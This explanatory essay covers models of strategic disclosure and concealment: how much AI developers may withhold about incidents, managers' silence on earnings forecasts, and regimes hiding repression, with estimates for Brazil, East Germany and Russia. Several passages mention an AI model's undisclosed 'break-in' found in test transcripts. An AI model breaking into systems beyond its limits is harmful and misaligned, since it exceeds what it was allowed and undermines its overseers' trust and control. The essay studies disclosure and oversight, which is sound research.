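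Outsiders cannot tell from the disclosed share how bad the problems are in general. Smith proves that, when values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of disclosure in Dye's model does not depend on their average or spread. If all of a developer's problems became worse by the same amount and outsiders knew it, the developer would disclose as often as before, because outsiders would expect worse from silence and the threshold would fall by the same amount.

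### What the formula takes for granted

Calculating *D* requires knowing the total number of problems, including those the developer said nothing about. In the illustration, that total is 100. An incident database contains only the 50 disclosures, which could be half of 100 problems or a tenth of 500. The formula would imply 25 withheld problems in the first case and 45 in the second.

The formula also assumes that mildness is evenly spread. If it follows a bell curve instead, a disclosed share of one half implies that about 22% of problems are withheld, rather than 25%. The estimate depends more on the reason for silence. If disclosure is costly, as in Verrecchia's model, and everyone knows that the developer has investigated everything, all the silence is concealment, and a developer that discloses half of its problems is withholding the other 50%.

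Researchers may be able to tell these two explanations apart from the disclosures themselves. When half of all problems become public, the worst one disclosed has a mildness of about 0.33 in Dye's model but 0.5 in Verrecchia's. *A simple structural estimator of disclosure costs* uses this kind of evidence to estimate a firm's disclosure cost from its lowest disclosure, its average disclosure and how often it discloses, without assuming a particular distribution. Estimated costs were higher where firms faced more competition, and firms with higher estimated costs later disclosed less. To do the same for AI incidents, researchers would need to score severity consistently and know the average severity of all problems, including hidden ones.

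The other assumptions are about behaviour. The developer must be no more likely to investigate serious problems than trivial ones, although in practice serious harm probably attracts more complaints and so more investigation. Nobody else can be revealing what the developer withholds, and outsiders must be as suspicious of silence as the theory requires. If they treat silence as average news, a developer that investigates three quarters of its problems will disclose 37.5% and withhold another 37.5%, but the formula would give a withheld share of only 23%.

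### Estimates of withheld corporate news

Accounting researchers have an advantage here. Every company has earnings every year, so they can record when one publishes no forecast. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic 2020) explains the basic method. Researchers count how often managers are silent, find how likely managers would have to be uninformed to produce that much silence in Dye's model, and then calculate how much of the silence must be strategic. This is the same calculation as *D*(1 − *D*), but with a bell curve.

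In practice, however, companies that issued a forecast last year are more likely to issue one this year. Marinovic therefore describes a version of the model in which a manager who is informed now will probably be informed next time. This gives the manager another reason to stay silent, because silence may persuade investors that the manager is uninformed and will remain so. Researchers fit this model by searching for the values that make the observed sequence of forecasts and silences most probable.

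Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated a model of this kind from annual earnings forecasts. They found that managers faced some obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time, such as not having the information. When managers did have information, they withheld it 17% of the time, and 24% of silent managers had something to disclose. Out of 100 opportunities to forecast, about 54 led to a forecast, 35 to unavoidable silence and 11 to strategic silence. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that investors' suspicion of silence reduced withholding by a third. Unravelling therefore seems to occur in this market but to stop well short of full disclosure.

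With *D* = 0.54, the simple formula puts the withheld share at 25%, more than twice their estimate. One likely reason for the gap is that firms differ in how often they are informed. Suppose half of all firms disclose 90% of the time and the other half 18%, which also averages 54%. If we apply the formula to each group separately, the withheld shares are 9% and 15%, or 12% overall. Pooling the disclosures of several AI developers, some of which investigate much more than others, would exaggerate concealment in the same way.

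The estimates also vary with the data and the model. In an earlier version of the study, which used quarterly forecasts, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic found that managers withheld information between 4.3% and 20.7% of the time when they were free to disclose it. For individual firms, they rejected the hypothesis of strategic reporting in between a third and two thirds of the sample. They predicted that the number of forecasts would rise by between 2.6% and 13.5% without strategic withholding.

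Smith doubts that Dye's model suits earnings forecasts at all, since it is hard to see how a firm could have no useful information about its own earnings. Smith also reports that, according to Bertomeu and colleagues, models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may forecast it to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure, motives that the basic models leave out. The estimates of 17% and 24% therefore depend on a theory that is known to miss part of what managers do. Companies do eventually have to publish their actual earnings, so researchers can learn what a silent manager was facing, but AI developers have no equivalent deadline for disclosing all their incidents.

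### Can the public tell that a developer has investigated?

Dye's model depends on whether outsiders can tell that a developer knows something. Milgrom stated that full disclosure requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where they can't to others. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a version of that case in which the audience is unsure both of the facts and of whether the speaker knows them. One of its examples is the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear about ten years later.

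Outsiders often don't know that there is an AI incident to investigate. Investors notice a missing earnings forecast because they expect one, but a developer that says nothing about a break-in by one of its agents looks the same as it does on any other day. System cards are more like the streetcar supplements, because each major model gets one and readers can compare them. If a developer reports the results of a particular test for several models and then omits them for the next, readers have good reason to be suspicious. But system cards mostly describe tests done before release and can't show what the developer later found in its users' conversations.

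A developer can remove the doubt by announcing a search. Once Anthropic had announced its wider search of test transcripts, for example, it could no longer plausibly claim ignorance of any serious break-in they contained. Its report ruled out only further incidents of similar or worse severity. If Anthropic had also established that there were no milder incidents, it would have had every reason to say so. Grossman's apple buyers would therefore conclude that milder incidents exist or that Anthropic hadn't checked for them, but they couldn't tell which.

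Developers usually investigate without announcing it, and Dye's model implies that they gain from this secrecy. In the example with *p* = 0.75, outsiders give a silent developer a score of 1/3. A developer that investigates in secret can publish the mild findings and withhold the rest, which earns it an average score of 5/9. On this reasoning, a silent developer has probably investigated. But the model omits the legal risk of written findings. A developer that avoids investigating because of that risk has no findings to hide, even though the harm is real.

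Outsiders can't easily tell these two kinds of silence apart. Anthropic says it learned of its models' January break-in only in August, but the public would have seen the same silence if the company had known all along.

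## The case that concealment can turn the count against the truth

In Dye's model, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. A repressive government can do much the same, because when the newspapers report nothing, the public can't tell whether nobody challenged the government or whether it crushed a challenge in secret. But Dye's manager only chooses whether to release existing news, whereas a government also chooses how much to repress. If hiding repression becomes easier, the government may repress more. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) analyses both choices and finds that visible repression can fall while total repression rises.

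### Activists, regime and public

The model has three players: activists, a regime, and a public that acts as one. With probability γ, activists organise and demand a change. With probability *q*, the change would benefit the public, in which case Titova and colleagues call the activists good. Otherwise the activists are bad, and their success would leave the public worse off, as when a revolution brings a harsher government to power.

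The regime knows whether activists have organised and which kind they are. It can concede to them, repress them openly, or repress them and conceal it at a cost *c*. Concealment includes false criminal charges, control of the press, and methods that leave little evidence. Brazil's military regime, for example, told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". All this takes skilled people, coordination and technology, so *c* varies from one occasion to the next, and only the regime knows its value.

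The public sees any concession or open repression, and otherwise sees no news. It then decides whether to protest. Protesting lowers its payoff by ρ, which the regime doesn't know. A protest succeeds only if the regime hasn't conceded and activists have organised, because a crowd without organisers soon goes home. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Regime | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 0 |
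| Regime concedes to good activists | 1 − α<sub>G</sub> | β<sub>G</sub> |
| Regime concedes to bad activists | 1 − α<sub>B</sub> | β<sub>B</sub> |
| Protest succeeds | 0 | β<sub>G</sub> or β<sub>B</sub> |

The regime also loses *c* if it conceals, and the public loses ρ if it protests. The regime loses more by conceding to bad activists than by conceding to good ones, so α<sub>G</sub> is smaller than α<sub>B</sub>. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

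Each of the regime's options has a drawback. A concession is safe but requires the regime to give up a lot. Open repression takes nothing from the regime directly, but it reveals to the public that there are organisers to join. Concealment keeps the public from learning this, but it uses up resources. The public doesn't want to take risks for activists who may turn out to be bad.

### What the regime does

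Titova and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulation in which γ = 0.4, *q* = 0.65, β<sub>G</sub> = 2.5, β<sub>B</sub> = −1, α<sub>G</sub> = 0.6 and α<sub>B</sub> > 0.6. Here, the cost of protest and the cost of concealment are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Activists organise in 400 of 1,000 periods, and they are good in 260 of these and bad in 140.

When concealment is not worthwhile for the regime, it always represses bad activists openly, because conceding to them would be too damaging. If it also repressed all good activists openly, the public would put the chance that the activists were good at 65% and expect to gain 0.65 × 2.5 − 0.35 × 1 = 1.275 from their success. The burden of protesting is never more than 1, so the public would always protest, and the regime would have done better to concede. But if the regime never repressed good activists openly, the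 public would take open repression as proof that the activists were bad and would stay at home. The regime could then repress good activists openly without risking protest.

In equilibrium, therefore, the regime represses some of the good activists openly and concedes to the rest. It represses just enough of them for the public to protest with probability 0.6 when it sees repression. The risk of open repression then equals the cost of a concession, α<sub>G</sub>, and the regime has no reason to prefer either. The share of good activists it represses openly, when it doesn't conceal, is

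κ = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × [*g* − β<sub>B</sub>] / [β<sub>G</sub> − *g*],

where *g* is the expected gain at which the public protests with probability α<sub>G</sub>. Here *g* is 0.6, so κ = (0.35/0.65) × (1.6/1.9), or about 0.45.

Concealment is worthwhile when it costs less than the protest risk it removes. The regime therefore conceals whenever *c* is below a threshold:

*c̃* = (chance of protest after open repression) − (chance of protest after no news).

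The public knows that the regime may be concealing repression when there is no news, so it still protests with some probability, which is 0.244 with these numbers. This makes the threshold 0.6 − 0.244 = 0.356. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the probability *H* that the cost falls below the threshold is also 0.356, and the regime conceals its repression in 142 of the 400 periods in which activists organise. No activists organise in another 600 periods, so the public sees no news in 742. The regime has concealed repression in 19% of these, and 19% of 1.275 gives an expected gain of 0.244, which leads to protest with probability 0.244. This matches the probability used to set the threshold, so the regime's behaviour and the public's suspicion are consistent with each other, as an equilibrium requires.

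The threshold for concealing repression is the same for good and bad activists, even though the regime loses less by conceding to good ones. The public can't see which kind it is dealing with, so open repression and concealment each carry the same protest risk for both kinds. The regime could have a different threshold for good activists only if it preferred conceding to them over repressing them openly. That preference couldn't last, because the regime would then openly repress only bad activists, the public would stay at home whenever it saw repression, and the regime would start to repress good activists openly too. Because the regime conceals its repression of both kinds equally, the public can infer from silence that activists are less likely to have organised, but it learns nothing about whether they are good.

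This result reverses if the regime finds good activists harder to satisfy than bad ones. Titova and colleagues show that the regime then concedes to bad activists, represses good ones openly, and conceals its repression of good ones more often.

In principle, there could be another equilibrium in which the regime never represses openly because it expects the public to treat any open repression as a sign of good activists. Titova and colleagues rule this out with the standard condition that people attribute an unexpected act to whoever stands to gain most from it. A regime facing bad activists gains most from open repression, so the public would infer that the activists are bad and wouldn't protest. The regime would then have no reason to hold back.

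The probabilities of the two kinds of repression are

revealed repression = γ(κ*q* + 1 − *q*)(1 − *H*)

concealed repression = γ*H*.

In the example, the regime represses openly in 166 periods, conceals its repression in 142 and concedes in 92. A human rights monitor who counted only open repression would miss almost half of the 308 periods with repression.

That total includes force against bad activists, which some people would call law enforcement. Even a regime that lost nothing by conceding to good activists would repress the bad ones in 140 of the 1,000 periods. Titova and colleagues count these cases because scholars disagree about when coercion is legitimate, and many would call it repression whoever the target is.

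### When hiding gets cheaper

Suppose new technology makes censorship easy enough that the regime conceals repression on more occasions. Without the technology, it would have repressed openly on 64% of these additional occasions and conceded on the other 36%. For every 100 additional acts of concealed repression, visible repression therefore falls by 64 acts, while total repression rises by 36.

In one version of the simulation, Titova and colleagues vary the minimum cost of concealment and keep the maximum at 1. The table shows the results per 1,000 periods for three values of the minimum.

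| Lowest concealment cost | Open repression | Concealed repression | Total repression | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 238 | 31 | 269 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 204 | 83 | 287 | 113 |
| 0 | 166 | 142 | 308 | 92 |

From the top row to the bottom, visible repression falls by 30% and total repression rises by 15%. Titova and colleagues prove that the two move in opposite directions whenever concealment becomes easier in all cases, provided that activists organise as often as before. The total rises because the regime now represses some activists to whom it would otherwise have made concessions. If it only hid acts that it would have committed anyway, the total would stay the same.

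The mistake can affect aid policy. Titova and colleagues note that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses ratings from the watchdog Freedom House to help decide which countries qualify for its money. A donor that relied on visible repression would reward the regime in the bottom row of the table and penalise the one in the top row, although the bottom-row regime represses more people.

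The same reasoning applies in reverse when monitors get better at finding what regimes hide. Fariss argued that stricter monitoring could make an unchanged government look worse. In this model, better monitoring can make a government look worse while its conduct improves, because a regime that can no longer easily hide repression will sometimes concede instead.

A change in the cost of protest can have a similar effect. Suppose heavier fines raise the lowest cost of protest from 0 to 0.2, while concealment costs again range from 0 to 1. The chance of protest after no news drops from 0.24 to 0.13. The chance of protest after open repression stays at 0.6, because the regime responds by openly repressing a larger share of good activists, which makes the public more sympathetic to the victims. Concealing repression is now safer for the regime relative to repressing openly, so it conceals more.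 Open repression falls from 166 periods to 143, while total repression rises from 308 to 331.

The count can also move in the same direction as total repression, however. If activists organise in 500 periods instead of 400 and nothing else changes, open repression rises from 166 to 225 and total repression from 308 to 376. Whether the two move together depends on what caused the change, and when the count falls, a monitor who sees only the count can't tell whether a regime faces fewer challenges or has become better at hiding its response.

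In Chile under Pinochet, people who lived near military bases were more likely to learn of repression that the regime tried to hide. Titova and colleagues therefore extend the model so that concealed repression sometimes becomes public. If leaks are rare enough, the modeled regime behaves much as before but conceals less, because concealment offers less protection. The visible count then includes some acts that the regime meant to hide.

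### Challenges that never happen

Repression can also be missing from the record because the regime never had to use it. If activists expect the regime to crush them, they may not organise, so the regime has nobody to repress. A count of repressive acts would then be low even if the regime concealed nothing.

In the model, activists weigh what they would gain from success, *b*, against what they would suffer from repression, *r*. They organise if

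*r*/*b* ≤ (probability that they get what they demand) / (probability that the regime represses them).

Activists can get what they demand through a concession or a successful protest. In the top row of the table, where the lowest concealment cost is 0.5, the ratio on the right is 1.03. With a lowest cost of 0, it falls to 0.73, because the regime concedes less often and the public seldom protests against what it can't see. Activists whose loss from repression would be 0.9 times their gain from success would organise in the first case but not in the second.

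The table leaves out this response because it fixes γ at 0.4. If enough activists stayed at home, total repression could fall along with visible repression, even though the regime had become harsher towards anyone who challenged it. Even a complete record of repressive acts would then wrongly make the regime look milder.

To account for deterrence, Titova and colleagues propose an index that adds the probability that nobody organises to the probability of total repression:

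index = (1 − γ) + total repression.

In the example, this is 0.6 + 0.308 = 0.908. Titova and colleagues also derive a way to calculate the index from visible repression and opinion surveys. The index counts every quiet period as a result of fear. They justify this by showing that activists in the model would almost always organise if the harm from repression were tiny compared with what they could win. In a real country, people may also stay at home because they have no demands. A well-governed country where nobody ever organised against the government would score 1, the worst possible result.

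This matters less for trends if γ stays constant, because γ then drops out of a comparison over time, as Titova, Canen and colleagues (2026) point out in slides that share the paper's title. But a regime that learns to hide repression more easily will probably discourage some activists, so γ is likely to change in the very cases where the visible trend is least reliable.

Concealment also makes it harder to study how the public reacts to repression. In the example, the public protests with probability 0.6 after open repression and 0.24 after no news. This 36-percentage-point difference is a poor measure of the effect of repression, because some of the periods with no news contain hidden repression, and silence itself makes the public doubt that there are any activists to support. Titova and colleagues instead compare protest after repression with the chance of protest before the public has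 learned anything about the regime's response. That chance is 0.4 × 1.275 = 0.51, so seeing repression raises it by only nine points.

### Evidence from dictatorships

The model assumes that hiding repression makes people less likely to protest. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu tested a related claim with a survey experiment about regimes that charge political opponents with nonpolitical crimes. Disguising repression lowered people's opinion of the dissident's morals, made them less willing to dissent on the dissident's behalf and increased their support for the repression. This gives a regime a good reason to disguise what it does. But the disguise worked partly by damaging the dissident's reputation, which can't happen in the model because the public knows nothing about a concealed act and so learns nothing about the dissident's character.

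Testing whether hidden and open repression move in opposite directions is harder, because researchers need records of acts that a government hid. Such records tend to appear only after the regime has fallen. In Guatemala, experts knew during the civil war that the police made dissidents disappear, but the extent became clear years later, through a truth commission and the discovery of secret police files.

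Brazil also had a truth commission, which published its final report on the military dictatorship in 2014. Titova and colleagues used the report to count the killings the regime hid in each year from 1964 to 1979. They measured open repression by the share of books submitted to the censors that the state banned. The correlation between the two was −0.45, significant at the 10% level, so the censors tended to ban a larger share of books in years with fewer hidden killings.

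The correlation has the sign the model predicts, but sixteen years are very few. If we treat the years as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to +0.06, which includes zero. Consecutive years under the same government are hardly independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The censorship records are also uneven. For information on banned books, Titova and colleagues cite Reimão's *Proíbo a publicação e circulação* (2014), which concentrates on the period after 1970. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Forbidden pages*, Reimão found 492 books that had been submitted to the censors, who banned 313, but she doesn't know how many files have been lost. Before a 1970 decree set up a regular procedure, the authorities seized books and raided bookshops haphazardly, so the share of submitted books that were banned means little for six of the sixteen years.

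Londero (2014) reports in *Livros pornográficos e o surto censório durante o governo Geisel (1974-1979)* that the censors banned only 21 books from 1970 to 1974, mostly under President Médici. Historians regard his government as the dictatorship's most repressive. In 1975, under President Geisel, who had promised a political opening, the censors banned 109 of the 132 books they examined. A regime that relied less on secret violence and more on open censorship would produce such figures.

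Londero discusses four other explanations, two of them from Reimão. The censors may have feared that the political opening would cost them their jobs and wanted to look necessary. Writers who had censored themselves under Médici may have become bolder. Officials had inherited a theory that communists were using erotic books to undermine Brazilian society, and Geisel needed to reassure conservatives who distrusted the opening. Most of the banned books were erotic, and ordinary citizens wrote letters demanding bans. None of this suggests that the state banned novels as a substitute for killing dissidents.

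Self-censorship under Médici would be an example of deterrence. If writers were too frightened to write books that the censors would have banned, the low number of bans in the early 1970s reflects severe repression. That would support the general warning against trusting visible counts, but for a different reason from concealment.

Even a strong negative correlation between open and concealed repression in the Brazilian data would not establish the model's most important claim, which is about total repression. If open acts fall by 50 and concealed acts rise by 30, the two move in opposite directions, but the total still falls, as the visible trend suggests. Testing the claim would require adding open and concealed acts together, and there is no sensible way to add banned novels to killings.

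*The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2023) avoids part of this problem by comparing two ways East Germany dealt with the same kind of opponent. It uses the archives of the Stasi, the secret police, which in the 1980s had one informant for every 89 citizens. The Stasi could imprison dissidents, which was visible, or harass them secretly, which it called decomposition. Agents sent forged love letters to break up marriages, spread rumours among friends, moved objects in people's flats to make them doubt their sanity, and ruined careers by pressuring employers.

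Steinert compared counties between 1983 and 1988 to see how the number of informants at the end of each year related to imprisonment and decomposition in the next. The Stasi sent more informants to places with more dissent, so Steinert controlled for the number of people each county office had registered as dissidents. Counties with many informants had on average about five fewer political imprisonments than counties with few, and the Stasi used decomposition more in them.

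The fall in imprisonment remained when Steinert excluded Leipzig's exceptional figures for 1988, controlled for wiretapping, and used the strength of West German television signals to isolate differences in surveillance that local dissent didn't cause. The increase in decomposition is less certain, because it was clearest when Steinert measured informants per head of population and lost statistical significance in some other tests.

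A larger network of informants makes secret harassment easier, much as better means of concealment would. But Steinert proposes another reason for the fall in imprisonment. The Stasi preferred jailing an innocent person to missing a dissident, so better information may have spared people it would otherwise have jailed by mistake. To that extent, repression really did fall. People in heavily watched counties may also have dissented less, although Steinert doubts this because few East Germans knew how many informants were around them. The study therefore supports the idea that a state that can more easily act in secret will replace visible methods with hidden ones, but it doesn't establish that total repression rose.

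If AI developers can also choose whether to prevent harm, admit it or hide it, making harm easier to hide could lead them to report fewer incidents while their systems do more harm.

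## The case that concealed acts can be calculated from revealed ones

The model that casts doubt on visible counts of repression may also offer a way to correct them. Titova and colleagues argue that a regime's decisions to reveal and to conceal repression depend on each other, so researchers can calculate how often it conceals repression from how often it reveals it, without finding any hidden acts. Besides a count of the visible acts, they would mainly need surveys that measure how seeing the regime repress activists changes people's opinion of those activists.

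### From visible repression to the total

In the model, activists organise with probability γ and are good with probability *q*. Before the public sees anything, *q* is also its belief that any activists are good. The regime openly represses bad activists more often than good ones, so the sight of repression lowers this belief to a smaller value, *q′*. Titova and colleagues prove that

total repression = γ − [(*q* − *q′*)/(1 − *q*)] × revealed repression.

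An invented example shows where this comes from. Activists organise in 800 of 1,000 periods (γ = 0.8), and 60% of them are good (*q* = 0.6). The regime conceals its repression in 30% of these periods (*H* = 0.3). In the rest, it openly represses all the bad activists and half of the good ones (κ = 0.5) and concedes to the other half.

| | Good activists | Bad activists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organise | 480 | 320 | 800 |
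| Concealed repression | 144 | 96 | 240 |
| Open repression | 168 | 224 | 392 |
| Concession | 168 | 0 | 168 |

Of the 392 groups of activists that the public sees repressed, 168 are good, so *q′* is 168/392, or 0.429.

A researcher who knows γ, *q*, *q′* and the 392 visible acts can recover the 240 hidden ones. About 57% of the visible acts were against bad activists, which makes 224. The regime never concedes to bad activists, so these 224 are all the cases in which it dealt with bad activists openly. It hides its repression of good and bad activists equally often, so bad activists must make up 40% of the cases it didn't hide, just as they make up 40% of all activists. The regime therefore acted openly in 224/0.4 = 560 periods, and it concealed repression in the other 240 of the 800. In symbols,

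concealed repression = γ − [(1 − *q′*)/(1 − *q*)] × revealed repression.

Adding revealed repression to both sides gives the formula for total repression. Here the total is 0.8 − (0.171/0.4) × 0.392 = 0.8 − 0.168 = 0.632.

### What the formula subtracts

The 0.168 that the formula subtracts is also the probability that the regime concedes, and in the model the two are always equal. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives *q′* = κ*q*/(κ*q* + 1 − *q*). It follows that

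(*q* − *q′*)/(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − κ)/(κ*q* + 1 − *q*).

Revealed repression is γ(κ*q* + 1 − *q*)(1 − *H*). When we multiply the two, the term κ*q* + 1 − *q* cancels and leaves

γ*q*(1 − κ)(1 − *H*).

This is the probability that good activists organise and the regime neither hides its response nor represses them, which means that it concedes. The formula therefore says that

total repression = γ − concessions.

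That is true by simple accounting. When activists organise, the regime either concedes or represses, so it repressed wherever it didn't concede. The model adds a way to infer concessions from public opinion. If the regime concedes to many good activists, the ones it openly represses are mostly bad, so the public's opinion of activists drops sharply when it sees repression. The drop is small if the regime concedes to hardly any, because repression then reveals little about its victims.

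The public can see concessions in the model, so a researcher could count them instead of using surveys. Concessions are harder to recognise in a real country, because a government can change a policy and deny that its opponents influenced the decision. But where researchers can count concessions, doing so is safer than relying on surveys. Suppose the regime takes more care to hide its repression of good activists, concealing it 40% of the time, compared with 15% for bad ones. It still hides 240 acts, but now it openly represses 272 bad activists and 144 good ones, and concedes to 144. Subtracting these concessions from 800 gives the correct total of 656. The survey formula gives 536, because it finds only 120 hidden acts.

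A much bigger obstacle is that both methods need γ. The periods in which activists organised include those in which the regime crushed them in secret, so a researcher who can't observe concealed repression can't observe γ either. In the example, the same visible acts, concessions and survey answers would be consistent with 40 hidden acts if activists organised in 600 periods, 240 if they organised in 800, and 440 if they organised in all 1,000. The observable data therefore can't determine the amount of concealed repression unless γ is established some other way. The formula from Dye's model had the same weakness, since it required the total number of problems.

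In their slides, Titova and colleagues suggest estimating γ from data, directly or from periods with data on total repression. Such periods are rare, and activists may have organised more or less often during them than they do now. The slides also suggest studying only trends, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because γ is unlikely to stay constant.

### An index without γ

The solution that Titova and colleagues adopt is the index described in the previous section, which adds the probability that nobody organises to total repression. Adding 1 − γ to the formula makes γ cancel:

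*R* = 1 − [(*q* − *q′*)/(1 − *q*)] × revealed repression.

In the example, *R* is 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, made up of 0.392 for open repression, 0.240 for concealed repression and 0.200 for periods in which no activists organised. To justify including those periods, Titova and colleagues also cite research on social movements that treats grievances as a permanent feature of society.

The subtracted term is the probability of a concession, so *R* is 1 minus that probability and can't separate concealed repression from the other components. A second regime that conceals nothing could also have an *R* of 0.832. Activists organise against it in 560 periods, and it represses them openly in 392 and concedes in 168. The other 440 periods are quiet, whereas the first regime had 200 quiet periods and 240 hidden acts. Researchers can thus calculate *R* without knowing γ, but they can't tell how much of *R*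 is concealed repression.

Titova and colleagues also define an index for good activists only, for readers who think a state may legitimately use force against harmful ones. It is

*R*<sub>G</sub> = *q* − [(*q* − *q′*)/(1 − *q*)] × revealed repression,

which is 0.432 in the example. The two indices always differ by exactly 1 − *q*.

### Estimates for Russia

In January 2026, Titova and colleagues described an application to Russia as a plan. Their April revision of the paper includes estimates of both indices for every month from 2020 to 2025.

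Titova and colleagues took *q* and *q′* from monthly surveys by VCIOM, a Russian polling organisation with ties to the government. VCIOM asks people whether they generally approve or disapprove of the opposition, on a scale from 0 to 100, and publishes the average at the end of each month. For each month, Titova and colleagues used the average from the end of the previous month as *q* and the average from the end of the month itself as *q′*.

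The measure of revealed repression is based on the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which records events from news articles and other public sources. It uses events in which Russian police, soldiers or other state forces targeted civilians, for example through attacks, abductions or excessive force against protesters. Revealed repression is the share of days in a month with at least one such event, so a day on which police beat one protester counts as much as a day of mass abductions.

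Revealed repression rose over the six years but still occurred on fewer than half the days of every month. It increased relatively sharply around the constitutional amendments of 2020, the arrest and later death of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the invasion of Ukraine. *R* stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout. Titova and colleagues conclude that the overall level of repression was similar in 2020 and 2024, and that the regime may have been concealing more of it in the earlier years, when less was visible, particularly before the invasion.

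They compared these results with three established annual measures, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1: Freedom House's ratings for freedom of expression and association, the civil liberties index of the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), and the Political Terror Scale, which scores countries on a five-point scale using Amnesty International's reports. Revealed repression followed a rising pattern similar to Freedom House's and especially V-Dem's. They report no such match with the Political Terror Scale.

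This agreement suggests that the ACLED data capture what experts can see. It can't confirm *R*, which differs from the expert measures because it is meant to include what experts miss.

### Why the index stays near 1

A flat line near the maximum could mean that Russia was almost as repressive as possible for six years. It could also result from the arithmetic. Suppose the opposition's approval falls from 30% to 28% in a month in which repression is visible on 40% of days. Then

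*R* = 1 − (0.02/0.70) × 0.4 = 0.99.

Even if approval fell from 30% to zero within the month, *R* would still be 0.83. When nobody records any repression, the formula subtracts nothing and *R* is 1, whether the regime is extremely secretive or represses no one.

When approval rises during a month with visible repression, the formula gives a value of *R* above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Titova and colleagues attribute such cases to noise in the estimates and cap *R* at 1. But the cap removes evidence that might count against the model, which predicts that approval falls after visible repression.

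*R* also depends on the length of the period. Suppose approval falls steadily from 35% to 25% over a year in which repression is visible on 40% of days. *R* is about 0.995 when calculated for each month but 0.94 when calculated for the whole year. The results differ because the formula multiplies a daily share by a change in opinion that builds up over the period.

Linking the months in a chain causes a deeper problem. In the model, the level to which the public's belief falls after it sees repression depends on the payoffs to the regime and the public, not on where the belief started. In the previous section's simulation, seeing repression lowers the belief that activists are good from 65% to 46%, the level at which the regime expects to lose as much from protest as from a concession. If the next month opened at 46% with the same payoffs, further repression couldn't lower the belief. The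 regime would never concede, and *R* would be exactly 1. For the belief to fall every month, something would have to restore it between months or change the payoffs each month. But the method uses one poll for both the end of one month and the start of the next, so it can't account for a recovery in between.

*R* may still be accurate for Russia, since any government that almost never gives way to its opponents should score close to 1. But monthly data of this kind would produce a similar score for many governments that give way quite often.

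Unlike the first index, the second, *R*<sub>G</sub>, fell over the period. Titova and colleagues suggest that Russians increasingly saw the state's targets as harmful, perhaps because repression had turned towards opponents of the war. But *R*<sub>G</sub> equals *R* − (1 − *q*), so when *R* is close to 1, *R*<sub>G</sub> is close to *q*. Its decline is therefore little more than the decline in the opposition's approval in VCIOM's own polls.

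### What the polls measure

The formula requires the probability that the activists' success would benefit the public, and using approval on a scale from 0 to 100 instead affects the result. Suppose people's approval score is always half the probability they have in mind, expressed as a percentage. In the earlier example, the belief falls from 0.6 to 0.429, so approval would fall from 30 to 21. *R* would be 0.95 instead of 0.83, and the estimated probability of concession would be less than a third of the true one. Titova and colleagues recommend a more direct question, such as how likely it is that the country would benefit if the opposition gained power, but the VCIOM surveys they used don't include it.

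Russians asked about "the opposition" may also have in mind people other than those the state represses. Levada Center's *Attitude towards the Russian opposition* reports that they consider Gennady Zyuganov, Leonid Slutsky, Sergei Mironov and Mikhail Khodorkovsky the most prominent opposition politicians. The first three lead parties in parliament. Politicians from the parliamentary opposition also get the highest approval, while Khodorkovsky and Yulia Navalnaya, Navalny's widow, are among those with the lowest. The repressed civilians in the ACLED data include some communists, but also journalists and supporters of Navalny. Approval of "the opposition" could therefore rise or fall even if opinions of those the state represses stay the same.

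Poll results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In March 2026, fewer than a third of VCIOM's respondents named Vladimir Putin when asked an open question about which politicians they trusted, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian pollster stops publishing Putin's 'open trust' figures as ratings slide*. More than 70% said they trusted him when asked about him directly. By early June, VCIOM had still not published the open question's results for April and May. This happened after the period that Titova and colleagues studied, but it shows that a pollster close to the state can withhold figures. A method for finding hidden repression would then depend on data that the same state can help to hide.

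Titova and colleagues acknowledge VCIOM's ties to the government and present their estimates as a proof of concept, not an analysis of Russian politics. They also defend using surveys in dictatorships. Researchers have asked Iranians about their support for protesters, for example, and have developed indirect questions that let people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Some recent studies find that people disguise their views less than scholars had assumed.

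Honest answers wouldn't be enough, however, because repression also has to cause the change in opinion. The Russian data offer some support for this, since approval of the opposition tended to be lower after months with more recorded repression (a correlation of −0.475). But repression was rising over these years while approval was falling, and two series that trend in opposite directions will be negatively correlated even if neither affects the other.

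A regime can also damage its opponents' reputation without openly repressing them, as Pan and colleagues found with nonpolitical charges. Titova and colleagues classify such charges as concealed repression. Suppose fabricated charges lower the opposition's approval to 20%, instead of the 28% in the earlier calculation. *R* then falls from 0.99 to 0.94, so a successful smear campaign makes the regime look less repressive.

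### Changes the formula can survive

Titova and colleagues show that the formula still holds after two changes to the model. The first adds a direct cost of open repression, such as foreign sanctions or lasting damage to reputation. This cost is higher when the public believes more strongly that the victims were good. The regime then openly represses fewer good activists and concedes to more of them. The public's opinion falls further when people see repression, and the formula correctly treats the larger fall as a result of the extra concessions.

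The second change allows some concealed acts to leak. The regime openly represses fewer good activists to make up for those whose concealed repression leaks, so *q′* stays the same, and the formula works as long as leaked acts count as revealed. This holds if leaks are rare enough and conceding to bad activists would hurt the regime enough.

In both versions, the regime never concedes to bad activists and hides its repression of good and bad activists equally often. The calculation relies on these two facts, which depend on the assumption that good activists are easier to satisfy. Titova and colleagues leave most other changes to the model for future research.

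They also acknowledge that the method depends on how the public reasons. If beliefs drift too far from what the regime does, the calculation fails. In the first example, suppose people react to repression half as strongly as Bayes' rule implies, so that their belief falls only to 0.514. The formula then gives 324 hidden acts instead of 240.

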